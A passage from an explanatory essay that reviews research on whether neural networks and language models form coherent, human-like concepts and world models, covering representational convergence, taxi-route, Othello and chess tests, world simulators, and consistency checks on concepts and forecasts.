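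None of this proves that minds will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, so a system that has to predict some observations from others through a narrow channel will tend to pass it along. The scout who had to write a short note for his commander was in this position. A natural latent is also the largest latent that satisfies redundancy, so a system that can't rely on any single observation will tend to keep track of it.

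### Where the guarantee runs out

Real systems can break the theorem's assumptions in several ways. For many pairs of observations, no interesting natural latent exists. An exact natural latent requires a fact that can be determined with certainty from either observation alone and that accounts for everything else they have in common. The weather in two neighbouring towns is related, but no such fact connects them.

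The two agents also have to divide their observations the same way and make the same predictions about them. If an AI guards a diamond using cameras that it understands far better than its owners do, its predictions will often differ from theirs. Even if the predictions matched, the natural latent might not be the one the owners care about. If a thief has stuck a picture of the diamond over the lens, the picture, rather than the diamond, connects one minute's footage with the next.

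Finally, a latent can determine something without making it easy to find. The product of two large prime numbers determines both primes, but recovering them can be infeasible for any computer. Similarly, a machine's latent might determine whether the diamond is safe, but only through a calculation nobody could ever carry out. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents make translation possible in principle, but that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

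### How to compare two networks

Whether real networks converge has to be measured, but there is no obvious way to do so. One network may represent a photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096. Even if the lists were equally long, the third number in one would have no reason to correspond to the third number in the other.

Researchers get around this by comparing relationships between representations. They give both networks the same inputs, or a picture to one and its caption to the other, and check whether inputs with similar representations in the first network also have similar representations in the second. *Representational similarity analysis*, which comes from neuroscience, lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two tables, one per network, of how similar each input is to every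 other. For each input, the *mutual nearest neighbours* score finds the ten closest other inputs in each network and counts how many appear on both lists.

An underground railway map illustrates the difference. It correctly shows which stations are next to each other but stretches the city centre and shrinks the suburbs. If we measured its similarity to an accurate map, it would score well on nearest neighbours and badly on any measure that uses all the distances.

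### The platonic hypothesis and its critics

Most current claims about convergence come from the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024. They held that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one network processes pictures and another processes text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), their explanation is that pictures and text are both projections of one underlying reality, and better models get closer to its true statistical structure. The name refers to Plato, who thought the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

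*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger networks would get higher similarity scores even if they had nothing in common. First, the similarity measure CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score, which rises with the length of the list of numbers representing each input, relative to the number of inputs. Larger networks use longer lists. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 10-layer networks have 100 pairs of layers to compare and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

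Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which text belongs to which picture, so that any remaining similarity must be accidental. They repeated the whole analysis for many shuffles, including the search for the best pair of layers, and set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the accidental scores exceeded. They then rescaled the real score *s* to (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or to zero if it fell below the threshold. Suppose two small networks score 0.44 with a threshold of 0.30, and two large ones score 0.52 with a threshold of 0.40. Both corrected scores are 0.20, so the apparent convergence disappears.

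They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, with 1,024 pictures and their texts. The figures below show how closely similarity tracked the capability of the language model, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (all pairs of inputs) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (all pairs of inputs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
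| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The nearest-neighbour score hardly needs correcting, because unrelated networks share only about 1% of their neighbours (10 out of 1,023), whatever their size. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with video. They also found that networks that give an input the same neighbours place those neighbours at different distances. They therefore proposed a weaker *Aristotelian* hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall layout.

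Other researchers have disputed this contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they look near or far. Nearest-neighbour scores use the identities of the neighbours, while CKA uses amounts of similarity. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction can remove the wider trend when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers. They consider global convergence an open question. The drop from 0.86 to 0.45 also stops short of zero.

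Few people doubt that networks converge in some way. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since some of the similarity may reflect spurious correlations. A more ordinary explanation is that the networks learn from similar data. People wrote the text and chose what to photograph, so networks that learn from both could resemble one another because they picked up the same human habits. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants machines to have human concepts, but it would be much weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns what minds of any kind would learn from the world itself.

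### Categories, typical birds and lizards

Networks could also resemble one another and still differ from people, so we need to compare them with people directly. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) uses three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, in which people judged how well 1,049 items fit into 34 categories. A robin, for example, is a very typical bird, and an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash. The paper compares these judgments with how more than 40 language models represent the same words.

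The first test used a standard algorithm to group each model's representations into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the best layers scored about 0.55 on average. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and did as well as some models a hundred times its size. Even simple word representations that predate large language models came close to the newer systems. So a language model can learn roughly how people sort things into categories such as furniture, fruit and birds without being large or particularly capable.

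The models did much worse at typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the representation of each item, such as "robin", was to that of its category, "bird", and correlated that closeness with people's typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best were usually worse at typicality than the input layer. But this test could miss typicality information that a model stores in some other form and uses when asked.

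The paper's most striking claim is that language models compress more efficiently than people, who keep apparently wasteful detail because it helps them think flexibly. The score for a set of categories is the sum of its complexity and distortion, and lower is better. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. Dividing 40 items into four equal groups gives 2 bits, while putting them all in one group gives none. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its group. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters.

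This comparison somewhat favours the models. The clustering algorithm reduces the distances between items and the centres of their groups, and the score then measures those distances in the model's own representations. Human categories weren't chosen to reduce these distances, so they would probably have more distortion even if people compressed just as efficiently when measured in their own representations. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's score and its results on a broad test of knowledge. The finding about typicality doesn't depend on this score and is better evidence that models and people organise categories differently.

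In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in Nature in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found similar differences in vision models and then tried to remove them. Their basic test is to pick the odd one out of three pictures. They pair the two pictures whose representations in the model are most similar and take the third as the model's answer.

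Collecting enough human answers to train a large model would be very expensive, so Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one model, the teacher, to imitate an existing set of human judgments. It matched 61.7% of them on a test where disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%. The teacher then judged a huge number of new picture triplets, and the researchers trained other vision models to reproduce its judgments. To see what had changed, they collected new human answers at three levels. Guessing would get a third of them right.

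| The three pictures show | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different kinds of thing | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two things from one category and one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

A model can beat the agreement among people because its answers count as right when they match the majority, and individuals often disagree with the majority. Before the extra training, these models were best at category boundaries, much as Shani's language models were, and some barely beat guessing on broad comparisons. One model represented lizards as similar to plants and fruit, probably because of their colour, texture or background. After the training, it represented them as similar to other animals. Two large Google models that handle text and pictures, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro,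 did about as well as the better vision models had before the extra training, so learning from language had not closed the gap.

The retrained models also became more useful. Their accuracy at recognising categories from a single labelled picture of each rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. They performed better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and their accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that machines often misclassify. They became less certain on the questions that took people longer to answer.

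This suggests that human concepts are more than an arbitrary choice among equally good ones, because a model that adopts them learns some things faster. But people chose the categories in all these tests, so a model that groups things as people do should have an advantage. We don't know whether the same training would help a model predict how a protein folds. The results also count against the strongest form of the natural abstraction hypothesis. If broad human distinctions such as animal versus plant were unavoidable, capable vision models should have learned them without this training.

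### What a language model is ready to say

All these studies start from concepts people already have and look for them in a machine. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, came closer to asking what a model's own concepts are and how many of them it could name. They studied Anthropic's Claude models using a method they call the *Jacobian lens*. At each layer, it estimates how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect the probability of every word, now or later in the text. Averaging these estimates over a thousand texts removes effects specific to one context. The result is a pattern of activity for each word that makes the model more likely to say that word if the context calls for it. Researchers can then check which of these patterns are active at any moment.

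When the model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" is active, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected answer in 70% of trials on two of the models and in 54% on a smaller one. The model can also use the same pattern to answer several kinds of question. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent together, as we would expect of a coherent model. But across 16 kinds of question, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when its strength was doubled.

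About 25 of these nameable patterns are active at a time, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. Yet they have a disproportionate effect on what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into a nameable part, with about 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. They then told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped one of these parts for the corresponding part of another item's representation. Swapping the nameable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

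The model does a lot without using the nameable part. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When they suppressed the ten most active patterns throughout the middle layers, the model could still classify sentences and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed nearly all questions that required an unspoken intermediate step.

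People may still be able to understand the other 90%. That figure is a share of variation, not of concepts, and much of that variation seems to be grammatical and other bookkeeping that linguists or programmers could describe. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that their method finds only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, so it can show "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction meant to hijack the model) only as two separate items. They cannot make sense of some of the word lists it produces.

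A model can also start putting information into words when a task requires it. The model could break lines of text at the right width while no pattern for a number was active. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number patterns appeared and the model answered correctly, so it had already been using information that it could put into words. The method can't show whether other parts of the model hold concepts that no words express, because it starts from a list of words and looks for what corresponds to each one.

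## How is a system tested for a coherent model of a map, a game or a physical world?

A network can have patterns that people recognise as streets, turns and junctions without having a map that joins them together. To find out whether a system has a coherent model, researchers use small worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a street plan, a board game or a set of planets orbiting a sun, so that they can compare what the system does with what the rules allow. Systems usually predict the next step very well, but they do much worse on tests of whether all their predictions could come from one model.

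### Legal moves without a map

In a simple example, a city block has a junction at each corner. Two-way streets run along its west, south and east sides, but the north side is a park with no street. A taxi starts at the northwest junction and drives along one side of the block at a time.

Researchers often tested networks by checking whether the step a network rated most likely was legal. A tiny program would score 100% on that test. It outputs south at the start and whenever the taxi has just gone north, and north in all other cases. But it doesn't keep track of whether the taxi is on the west or the east side of the block, so it has nothing we could call a map.

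*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

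There is also a proof that a program must have the whole world right if it allows exactly the legal steps in every situation. Real networks only come close to this, and a program can come very close without knowing anything, as the Connect-4 program shows.

### Comparing routes

The solution is to look further ahead. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, covers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If two routes lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations are legal after both, whereas routes to different states differ in at least one legal continuation, provided that no state is listed twice under different names.

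Vafa and colleagues turn each half of the theorem into a test. The *compression* test checks whether a network treats two routes to the same state alike, and the *distinction* test checks whether it separates routes to different states. On our block, they might use these routes:

| Test | Two routes from the start | Where they end | What a coherent model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | "south" and "south, east, west" | Both at the southwest junction | Allow the same continuations after both |
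| Distinction | "south, north" and "south, east, north" | Northwest and northeast junctions | Allow "south, east" only after the first and "south, west" only after the second |

Suppose that drivers in the training data never double back. After "south", a network might correctly allow "east, north". After "south, east, west", it might reject another "east", although the taxi is at the same junction. This single difference makes the network fail the compression test for that pair of routes.

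The distinction test shows why checking only the next step isn't enough. South is the only legal direction from both northern junctions, so a network that confuses them will still get the next step right, and its mistake will appear on the step after that.

Distinction is scored by recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of the real differences that the network reproduces. Among continuations of up to two steps, only "south, east" is legal from the northwest junction but not from the northeast one, so a network that allows it after both routes has a recall of 0. *Precision* is the share of the network's own distinctions that are real. If another network allows both "south, east" and "south, south" after the first route but neither after the second, its recall is 1 but its precision is a half, because no street continues south for the second step of "south, south".

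A trained network gives every direction some probability, so in their main experiments the researchers count a direction as allowed only if the network gives it a probability above 1%. They can't check every continuation, so they sample 30 when testing compression.

Neither test depends on how a network represents junctions. A network that divided the city in a way nobody could recognise would still pass if it allowed the right routes. The tests therefore help show whether a system's picture of the world is consistent, but not whether people share that picture.

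### Taxis in Manhattan

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records and built routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They turned each route into a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained networks to predict the next direction, without giving them a map.

One network was trained on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes in varying simulated traffic, and a third on random wandering. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced for new trips were possible, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest available. The researchers could also usually identify the taxi's current junction from the network's internal activity.

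| Training routes | Next direction legal | Junction readable | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest in traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network that learned from random routes could tell places apart almost perfectly, but it treated two routes to the same place alike only half the time. Its score on this second test, called compression, was 100% when the researchers looked only one step ahead.

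The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. They started from the real junctions, used real streets wherever they could, and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting maps contained streets that crossed above others and streets that set off in one direction but led in another. These results aren't explained by the networks having a good map and making occasional mistakes when writing out directions. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes, at the network's own error rate, the map drawn from those routes looked far more like Manhattan.

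The networks' maps mattered when something went wrong on the way. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen direction with the legal one that it considered least likely, and let it continue from there. When this happened at 1% of steps, the share of possible routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%. At 10% of steps, it fell to 6%. (Quanta's account of the experiment speaks of blocked streets, but the researchers forced wrong turns and left the streets open.)

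The training routes averaged about 38 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about 68% of routes that long would have no detour. The network's success rate fell to 66%, so it seems to have failed nearly every time it had to recover from even one wrong turn.

The network trained on random routes did much better, and still found possible routes about half the time when the researchers overrode it at 75% of steps. This supports the distinction test, on which it had scored far above the others. It also casts some doubt on the compression test, because the network failed half of that test but could still handle most detours. The compression test is strict, since one bad continuation out of 30 is enough to fail, and some failures may involve routes that a taxi would rarely take.

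The researchers found a similar contrast between two networks that others had trained on Othello. A network trained on artificial games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both parts of distinction, and it could almost always continue legally after its moves were overridden. One trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and when the researchers overrode 10% of its moves, at most 5% of its games stayed legal to the end. Expert players, like taxi drivers who choose sensible routes, cover only a small part of what is possible, so training only on their games does little to teach a network the rest.

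Students found clashing rules inside an Othello network of this kind, trained on artificial games, so such rules don't necessarily make a network's play incoherent.

### From orbits to forces

These tests examine a network while it does the task it was trained for. People with a good model can also use it for new tasks. Johannes Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits well enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton's laws explain those orbits and also apply to problems that have nothing to do with planets.

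In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict planetary orbits had also learned Newtonian mechanics. Their method is the *inductive bias probe*. A small set of examples fits many rules, and a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some kinds of rule rather than others. If a network has a particular world model, it should settle on rules that fit that model when trained on a few examples of a new quantity.

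Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers (parameters) to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for systems it had not seen. They then gave copies of the network 100 small new tasks, each with 100 examples. In every task, the answer was a simple function of the quantities that matter in Newtonian mechanics: masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for planets in very different situations, and different answers for planets in nearly the same situation.

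The clearest test used gravity. Newton's law says that the force *F* between a planet and its sun is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on examples of this force and had it predict the rest. They then used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. For five different samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

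*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

which says that gravity doesn't depend on distance. Two of the others also left distance out.

A network cannot learn a planet's mass from its orbit alone when the planet is far lighter than its sun, because a heavy planet and a light one follow the same path, though the force on the heavy one is greater. But the researchers included two force readings from each test system among the examples. One would be enough for anybody who knew the law, since the masses stay the same within a system and only the distance changes. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion depends on both, and got another wrong formula. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did lead to Newton's law in all five samples.

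The strange formulas are weaker evidence than the bad predictions, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, even when the numbers follow no law. So the network may have used no law of gravity at all, rather than a different one for each sample.

The same paper suggests what such networks learn instead. In Othello, the probe teaches a network a new yes-or-no label for some positions, then checks whether it gives matching answers for different games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a standard network trained on millions of games scored 0.70, and an untrained copy scored 0.71. Training made the network worse at telling different boards apart, lowering its score on that test from 0.84 to 0.62. It was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal next moves. On our city block, this would mean confusing the two northern junctions because south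 is the only way out of both. A network trained to reproduce the whole board often got the board wrong but the legal moves right.

Training a network to predict the next step rewards it only for representing what affects that step. Other information about the state is worth tracking only if it matters soon enough and often enough. Still, networks can learn things that are useful beyond their original task. The Othello network correctly identified which player had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network without the earlier training.

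### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Random testing can miss rare weaknesses, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for them. They trained 24 networks on written chess games and tested whether each was *sound*, meaning it never plays an illegal move after a legal sequence of moves. A sound network doesn't have to know every legal move. A single counterexample proves that a network isn't sound, and the test doesn't require choosing a probability above which a move counts as allowed.

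Their strongest opponent plays white. For each legal move, it checks the probability the network would then give to its most likely illegal reply, and it plays the move that makes this probability highest. White makes only legal moves, so any illegal move in the game is the network's error.

The 24 networks covered every combination of six sets of games and four ways of training. Three sets contained random legal games, and three contained games played by people or chess programs. Some networks learned to predict the next move in the usual way, and others learned the probabilities of all legal moves at once. Half of each group were also trained to output the whole board.

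None of the networks was sound. On ordinary test games, those trained on the largest sets chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time, but the strongest opponent usually found a way to make them fail. These are results for networks trained in the usual way:

| Training games | Illegal move against a random opponent | Illegal move against the strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games | 95% | nearly 100% |
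| 10 million random games | 67% | 97% |
| 16 million human games | 11% | 38–39% |
| 16 million human games, tested after 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

The network trained on human games looked fairly reliable until the researchers started it from positions that people rarely reach. It had learned to steer the game towards familiar positions, which hid the gaps in its knowledge of the rules. Networks trained on sensible taxi routes had the same weakness.

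Many networks also broke down suddenly when a game went beyond 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. This was especially common in networks that had learned the probabilities of all legal moves from large sets of games. The rules of chess don't change after 150 moves, so a network that tracked the pieces and applied the rules would have no reason to fail there.

Some networks also reported the board, but this barely made their play more reliable. The researchers also tested these networks against an opponent that aimed to confuse the board report. When this opponent provoked an illegal move from a network trained on one of the large sets, in 81% to 98% of cases the reported board showed that the move was illegal. In those cases, the network played the move even though it had enough information about the board to rule it out.

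This resembles Lewis's two beliefs about Nassau Street, except that here researchers can measure how separate the compartments are. Balogh and Jelasity compared two changes to the network's final internal activity, one that would improve the board report and one that would improve the next move. The directions of these changes were almost unrelated. Reading a correct board from a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

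### Keeping a world going

Many tasks last longer than the hundred or so moves of a chess game and take place in worlds that are harder to describe in full than a chessboard. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to simulate such worlds. The model receives a description of a situation and an action, such as opening a drawer, and has to write what happens next.

To test a simulator over a long run, researchers had an AI agent carry out a whole task inside it, then repeated the agent's actions in the real environment to see whether they worked. The *consistency ratio* is the success rate of these repeated actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. For example, GPT-5 completed 91% of household tasks when it worked in the real environment. Its actions from the simulator succeeded in the real environment 86.67% of the time,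 which gives a ratio of 0.95.

The average ratio over seven agents was 96% for household tasks, 91% for science experiments and 92% for text adventures when the simulator was based on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model. In an online shop it was typically below 80%. The shop is harder because the simulator has to invent search results, and nothing earlier in the session determines which products a real shop would list. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for one agent (GPT-4o) rose from 56% to nearly 100%. This suggests that the simulator had mainly lacked facts about the shop's stock, which coherence could not supply.

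A high ratio also doesn't prove that the simulated world was free of contradictions. If the contents of a cupboard change for no reason but the agent never opens it, the plan will still work. Ratios were often lower for agents that behaved differently from the one whose actions the simulator had learned from. GPT-4o-mini's ratio in the science environment was only 70%.

Pictures and video raise the same problem. *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* (2026) introduces CoW-Bench, which tests systems that generate several frames of a scene for three kinds of consistency. Modal consistency means that the pictures match the words. Spatial consistency means that objects keep their shape and still exist when something hides them. Temporal consistency means that events follow from their causes and obey physics. Some tests combine two of these, for example by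 requiring a system to keep a place the same while the viewer moves through it.

Some of what these tests measure is accuracy rather than consistency. A film is inconsistent if a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out as a cube, but if balls always fall upwards in it, it is only inaccurate.

The most demanding of these tests is *World Agent*, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026. In this test, a language model keeps a world running by reading a story in instalments and using software tools to update a record of where everybody is, what they have and what they can do. Suppose a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to get in. The model has to record not only that the gate ends up open but also that the courier handed over the card, even if the story leaves this out, and it has to record the handover before the guard uses the card.

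Chen and colleagues use three levels of difficulty for this part. At the easiest level, the model is given all the kinds of object, the individual objects and the actions they make possible. At the middle level, it must define the actions itself, and at the hardest, it is given only a map. The eight models tested scored steadily lower as they were given less of this structure. We can't attribute the whole drop to incoherence, because the models also had more to build.

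Comparing individual events avoids this problem. The benchmark separately scores whether required events happened and whether they happened in the right relation to one another. Averaged over the levels, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash scored 0.744 for events but 0.580 for relations, and GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.752 and 0.574. Every model was weakest on relations of cause and effect. In a separate set of tasks, models had to predict how a world would develop under fixed rules, and a program compared each predicted change with the true one. When they had to work out the effects of a plan in advance, DeepSeek scored 0.159 and GLM scored 0.143, where 1 is perfect.

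### Do these results apply to large models?

A fair objection is that most of these networks are tiny by current standards and were trained only on street directions, orbits or game moves. Large language models are trained on physics textbooks and the rules of chess, and they can reason in words before they answer, which none of the small networks could do.

The small networks also had the advantage of being trained on millions of examples from a single simple world, with no errors or lies among them. If learning to predict the next step always produced a coherent model, it should have done so here. These experiments are therefore good evidence against a general rule, but they can't show whether any particular large model is incoherent. The Othello network trained on artificial games did succeed, so even a small network can pass, given the right data.

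In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight large language models a similar test, using puzzles about three people in three seats. The state of such a puzzle is the set of seating plans that the clues still allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one answer, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often judged the same new clue differently after two sets of clues that allowed the same seating plans. Seven of the eight models scored below 0.40.

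Random mistakes could explain a score like GPT-4's. The test compares judgments on up to five new clues for each pair. A model that judged each clue correctly 84% of the time, and made its mistakes independently, would give matching judgments on all five clues for only about 21% of pairs. Such a model would be unreliable without necessarily having a distorted picture of the seats.

The 2025 orbit study included a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most advanced models at the time. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Vafa and colleagues didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most predictions were poor. All three models could surely have recited Newton's law, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. But the test covered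 only five solar systems, and the researchers couldn't run the full probe because they couldn't retrain these models.

Li and colleagues used their text worlds to test how well GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the next state. Given three examples, GPT-5 matched the true description exactly in 67% of household cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 77%, while the small model trained for the task did so in more than 99%. An exact match requires the right wording as well as the right facts, which favours a model trained on thousands of descriptions in the same style.

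Of these studies, only *World Agent* tested models released in the second half of 2026. The models it names include fast, light versions rather than the strongest systems of the day. The compression and distinction tests included no model beyond GPT-4. Today's frontier systems are much more capable than the large models in the earlier studies, so those models' scores are a poor guide to how a current system would do.

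These tests are hard to repeat on current systems. Companies rarely reveal the probabilities their models give to each possible next step, and outsiders usually can't retrain the models. All the tests also need a world whose rules somebody can write down, so they suit streets and chess but not ideas like fairness. For those ideas, researchers have to compare a model's statements with one another.

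The result can also depend on what counts as the system. A language model that can write and run programs could store the streets of Manhattan in a file and use a standard route-finding program, so it might pass every test in the taxi study even if its network alone failed them all.

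## Are a language model's statements consistent, and is that a sign of truth?

Researchers test how a language model handles a concept such as irony, which has no complete rules like those of chess, by asking about it in several ways and checking whether the answers are consistent. Models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed such checks, even on concepts they could define correctly. A contradiction proves that the model has made a mistake somewhere, but consistent answers are much weaker evidence that it is right, because a false picture can be as consistent as a true one.

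### Exams designed for people

An examiner can find out whether a student understands haikus without asking about every poem, because people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. A student might think, for example, that the three lines have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. He would then get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku he wrote, so one question about the definition would be enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

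Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when this reasoning also works for machines. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid. A *keystone* is a set of questions that a person can answer correctly only with the correct interpretation. If a machine can have interpretations that no person would have, it might answer every keystone question correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the façades known as Potemkin villages.

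GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When researchers told it to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and it recognised this when they asked. A person who knew the rule and could hear the mistake would have chosen other words.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the time both at writing a new example and at editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. When judging whether an existing example fitted, it was wrong just over a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for guessing.

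Correctly defining a concept may be weak evidence that a model understands it, since the model has read thousands of definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated stricter exams, which also required several correct judgments about examples, but models that passed these did only modestly better on further questions. The tasks might also be too hard for people. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but comparing the models' scores with people's would have been more convincing.

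### Marking its own work

A model that misapplies a concept might still have a consistent notion of it that differs slightly from ours. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether what it had written was an example. The *incoherence* score is twice the share of cases in which the two responses conflicted, so 0 means they never did and 1 is what guessing would produce. The scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, whose responses conflicted in about a third of cases.

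Models that agreed with themselves weren't necessarily better at using the concepts:

| Model | Incoherence | Failures when writing examples | Failures when editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 62% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.61 | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 38% | 35% |

All these tests covered only seven models, so we can't conclude that incoherence helps. But DeepSeek-R1 shows that a model can give consistent answers nearly every time and still be wrong about half the time on a related task.

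A second test covers many more subjects. The model answers an exam question, writes and answers related questions, and later marks its own answers. In one case, a Claude model imagined a family reunion where someone says, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." The two relatives' great-grandfathers were brothers, which makes their grandparents first cousins, their parents second cousins, and the two of them third cousins. The model answered "third cousins" but rejected this answer when marking it.

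Every such mismatch means that either the answer or the marking was wrong. The researchers also had models deliberately write slightly wrong answers, so that a model couldn't do well by approving everything. On average, the marks were wrong about 31% of the time, and the models may have made further mistakes that they didn't detect. Even o3-mini, whose judgments of its own examples had almost always been consistent, gave the wrong mark about a third of the time, so consistency on one kind of question doesn't reliably predict consistency on another.

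Current models are much more capable, so these figures may greatly overstate how often current models contradict themselves. The argument about exams applies to any machine whose mistakes differ from people's, so it doesn't depend on the figures.

### Forecasts that don't add up

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody can score a prediction about 2028 until 2028. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of related events, one at a time, and checked whether the answers obeyed ten rules of probability.

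To compare violations of different rules, they calculated how much a trader could be certain of winning from the forecaster. (Such a guaranteed loss for the forecaster is a Dutch book.) Suppose that a model gives a 50% chance that a strike will happen and a 60% chance that it won't. The trader can change both probabilities. For each one, she gains the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, divided by the probability the model gave to it. If she changes them to 45% and 55%, her total gain is:

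- ln(0.45/0.50) + ln(0.45/0.40) ≈ 0.012 if there is a strike
- ln(0.55/0.50) + ln(0.55/0.60) ≈ 0.008 if there isn't

By choosing about 44.95% and 55.05% instead, she can make sure of about 0.010 either way. No other choice guarantees her more, so this is the size of the violation. In general, if a forecaster gives probability *a* to a claim and *b* to its negation, the violation is

−2 ln( √(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*) )

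The sum of the probabilities 89% and 1% is also ten points off 100%, but their violation is 0.057, almost six times as large. The larger violation makes sense because a forecaster that gives something a 1% chance when its other answer implies 11% is making a serious mistake.

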